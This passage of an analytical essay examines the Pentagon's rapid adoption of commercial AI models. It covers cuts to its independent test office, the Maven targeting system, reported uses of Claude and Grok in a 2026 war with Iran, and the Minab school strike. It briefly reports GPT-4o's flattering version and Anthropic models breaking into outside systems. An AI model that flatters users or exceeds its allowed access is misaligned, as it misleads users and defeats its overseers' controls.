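A 30-day gap even offers some protection, because the public finds the worst faults before the military installs the model. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days, so a military that took a month to install it would never have used it. But the strategy sets 30 days as a maximum, so the military may install a model sooner. A month of public use for tasks such as homework and marketing copy also reveals little about how well a model summarises intelligence reports.

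Hegseth's argument for speed is weakest when he applies it broadly, because mistakes matter more in some uses than in others. A bad job description wastes a few minutes, and its author can fix it. But the strategy also covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth's comparison, like Rumsfeld's claim that some missile defence was better than none, has to be judged separately for each use. GAO doubts that caution and speed conflict as much as Hegseth suggests, and argues in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that requiring mature technologies could help the Pentagon to deliver faster.

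### Fewer testers

The Pentagon was cutting its independent test office, DOT&E, while it prepared to adopt these models. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to reduce its civilian staff. Authorised civilian positions fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The figures in a GAO breakdown add up to 89 before the cut and 30 after it, rising to 45 by January 2026.

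The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times (2026) reported that the cuts don't explain all of the drop, since some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they now had too many programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

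The Office of Senator Warren (2026) also pointed out that DOT&E had lost the senior civilians who gave it "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the watchdog group POGO objected that DOT&E had stopped overseeing operational testing of the Army's new rifle. Congress had created DOT&E partly because of deadly malfunctions in an earlier rifle, the M16.

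DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics. The office plans to study which skills the Pentagon's testers lack after the recent reductions. The reductions had already had an effect in August 2025, when DOT&E lacked the staff to observe a cybersecurity test of the department's Microsoft office software.

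The annual report also shows that early fielding can leave too little evidence to judge a system. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and a lack of operational testing before early fielding was one reason the others fell short. In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, it had too little data from early fielding and early tests for a full judgement. Of the 11 systems it could judge, it found 4 operationally effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of a decline, because a result this low would occur about one year in five even if the true rate were still 53 percent.

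DOT&E intends to learn from use by collecting data from early versions in the field and working with companies to build diagnostics into their software. This approach could suit AI models well, but someone with the right skills has to read the diagnostics.

### Which civilian conditions survive

Military service changes most of the conditions that a lab relies on to learn from civilian use, and how much they change depends on the model's job.

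| Condition | Office work | Choosing targets |
|---|---|---|
| The lab can see failures | Only if the Pentagon shares its records | Rarely, since the records are likely to be classified |
| Users can stop using the model | With difficulty | Not if commanders require it |
| Nobody is trying to cause failures | Mostly | No |
| People harmed can report it | Often | Almost never |
| The lab can restrict dangerous uses | Only within its contract | Only within its contract |
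| Someone can undo the damage | Usually | No |

Labs find many faults by searching their own records, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems. Engineers without clearance can't search records on a classified network. The Pentagon plans to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies. If an analyst on a classified network discovers that a model misreads a certain kind of report, secrecy may prevent the lab from finding out, leaving the fault in place for its other customers.

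Opting out is difficult even for office staff. Within two months of the launch, five of the six military services had made GenAI.mil their standard AI platform, and a poster in the Pentagon said employees were "highly encouraged" to use it (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). A junior soldier may not feel free to ignore that encouragement, even though it is not an order.

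A clean record is less reassuring when an enemy can adapt to the system. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the targeting software Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since then, but an enemy who learns which conditions cause errors can add camouflage or move in fog, which would lower Maven's accuracy in war below its peacetime average.

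Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts and to choose models whose usage policies don't limit lawful military applications. There is a good democratic argument for this, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. But under these terms a lab can't hold back a lawful military use until the evidence improves, a safeguard labs have used since GPT-3.

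Another problem is how the strategy measures success, since future funding depends mainly on how much people use each tool and on its effect on missions. GPT-4o's flattery scored well on usage and approval, and a targeting tool could score well by producing many targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

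The military has some advantages over a civilian lab. It knows who its users are, and it can order them into a realistic exercise, record everything they do and question them afterwards. For office work, these advantages may make up for most of what is missing. For targeting, they help only before a strike, or after it if someone investigates.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and match weapons to them, which reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and O'Connor reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days,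 according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, but accounts of what Claude did differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Futurism, relaying *The New York Times*, reported that it helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which would be a much larger role. Claude may not have been the only commercial model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the government told a court it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran.

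### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike.

The press reports largely agree that the target information was out of date. The school's building had once belonged to a military base but was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike it had public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. According to *The New York Times* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which ran the war. *The Decoder*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that an analyst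 had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the computer systems were not connected.

The reports disagree about AI's role. Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets the military had built up over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's September investigation listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the findings by naming only AI.

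Both accounts could be partly right. Maven may have displayed an old record as it received it, and people may have trusted the record more because it came from a modern system. But no public evidence shows that this happened, or that Claude or any other model selected the school or even processed its file. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Targeting can also go badly wrong without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

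Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A human decision provides some protection, but less if the person has only a few minutes and sees only the outdated label. If Anthropic's chief executive could not find out whether Claude was involved, the company could hardly use the case to make Claude safer.

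### How much the Pentagon could learn

The Pentagon is in a better position to learn from Minab, but the process has been slow. A week after the strike, its reviewers had evidence that outdated intelligence was partly responsible. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

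By the time the investigators finished, American forces had struck roughly 13,000 targets. If, hypothetically, one target record in 1,000 had an error like the one at Minab, the forces would have hit about 13 wrong sites. Commanders could have started rechecking the target list after the first week, but the public does not know whether they did.

The people best placed to report such an error were dead or lived in a country at war with the one that made it. At Minab, journalists and satellite images provided the evidence instead. A mistaken strike on a single house might attract no attention, and the military would then count it as a success. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. Without checks, he said, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

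Finding this fault didn't require a war, though. Albergotti reports that an internet search could have revealed the school. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare old and new images of a site and search for its name, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 analysts, and they could do most of it before the war. A real review involves much more, but the check that mattered at Minab would have taken little effort compared with the strike.

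Testing Claude alone would not have revealed the fault either, because even an accurate summary would have repeated the error in the record. Testers would have to examine the whole process, including the database and the people who approve targets. They could, for example, add disguised records of schools and clinics to a practice target list, run the exercise at wartime speed, and count how many the reviewers caught. DOT&E already wants testers to measure the workload and fatigue of people who use AI-enabled systems, and this exercise would show how much those factors matter.

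AI could also do some of the checking. Software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel, and Albergotti says reviewers can request such a comparison when they notice something odd. It is not known whether anyone requested one at Minab. A model could run the comparison on every target, whether or not a reviewer had noticed anything, and also search public records for schools. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them.
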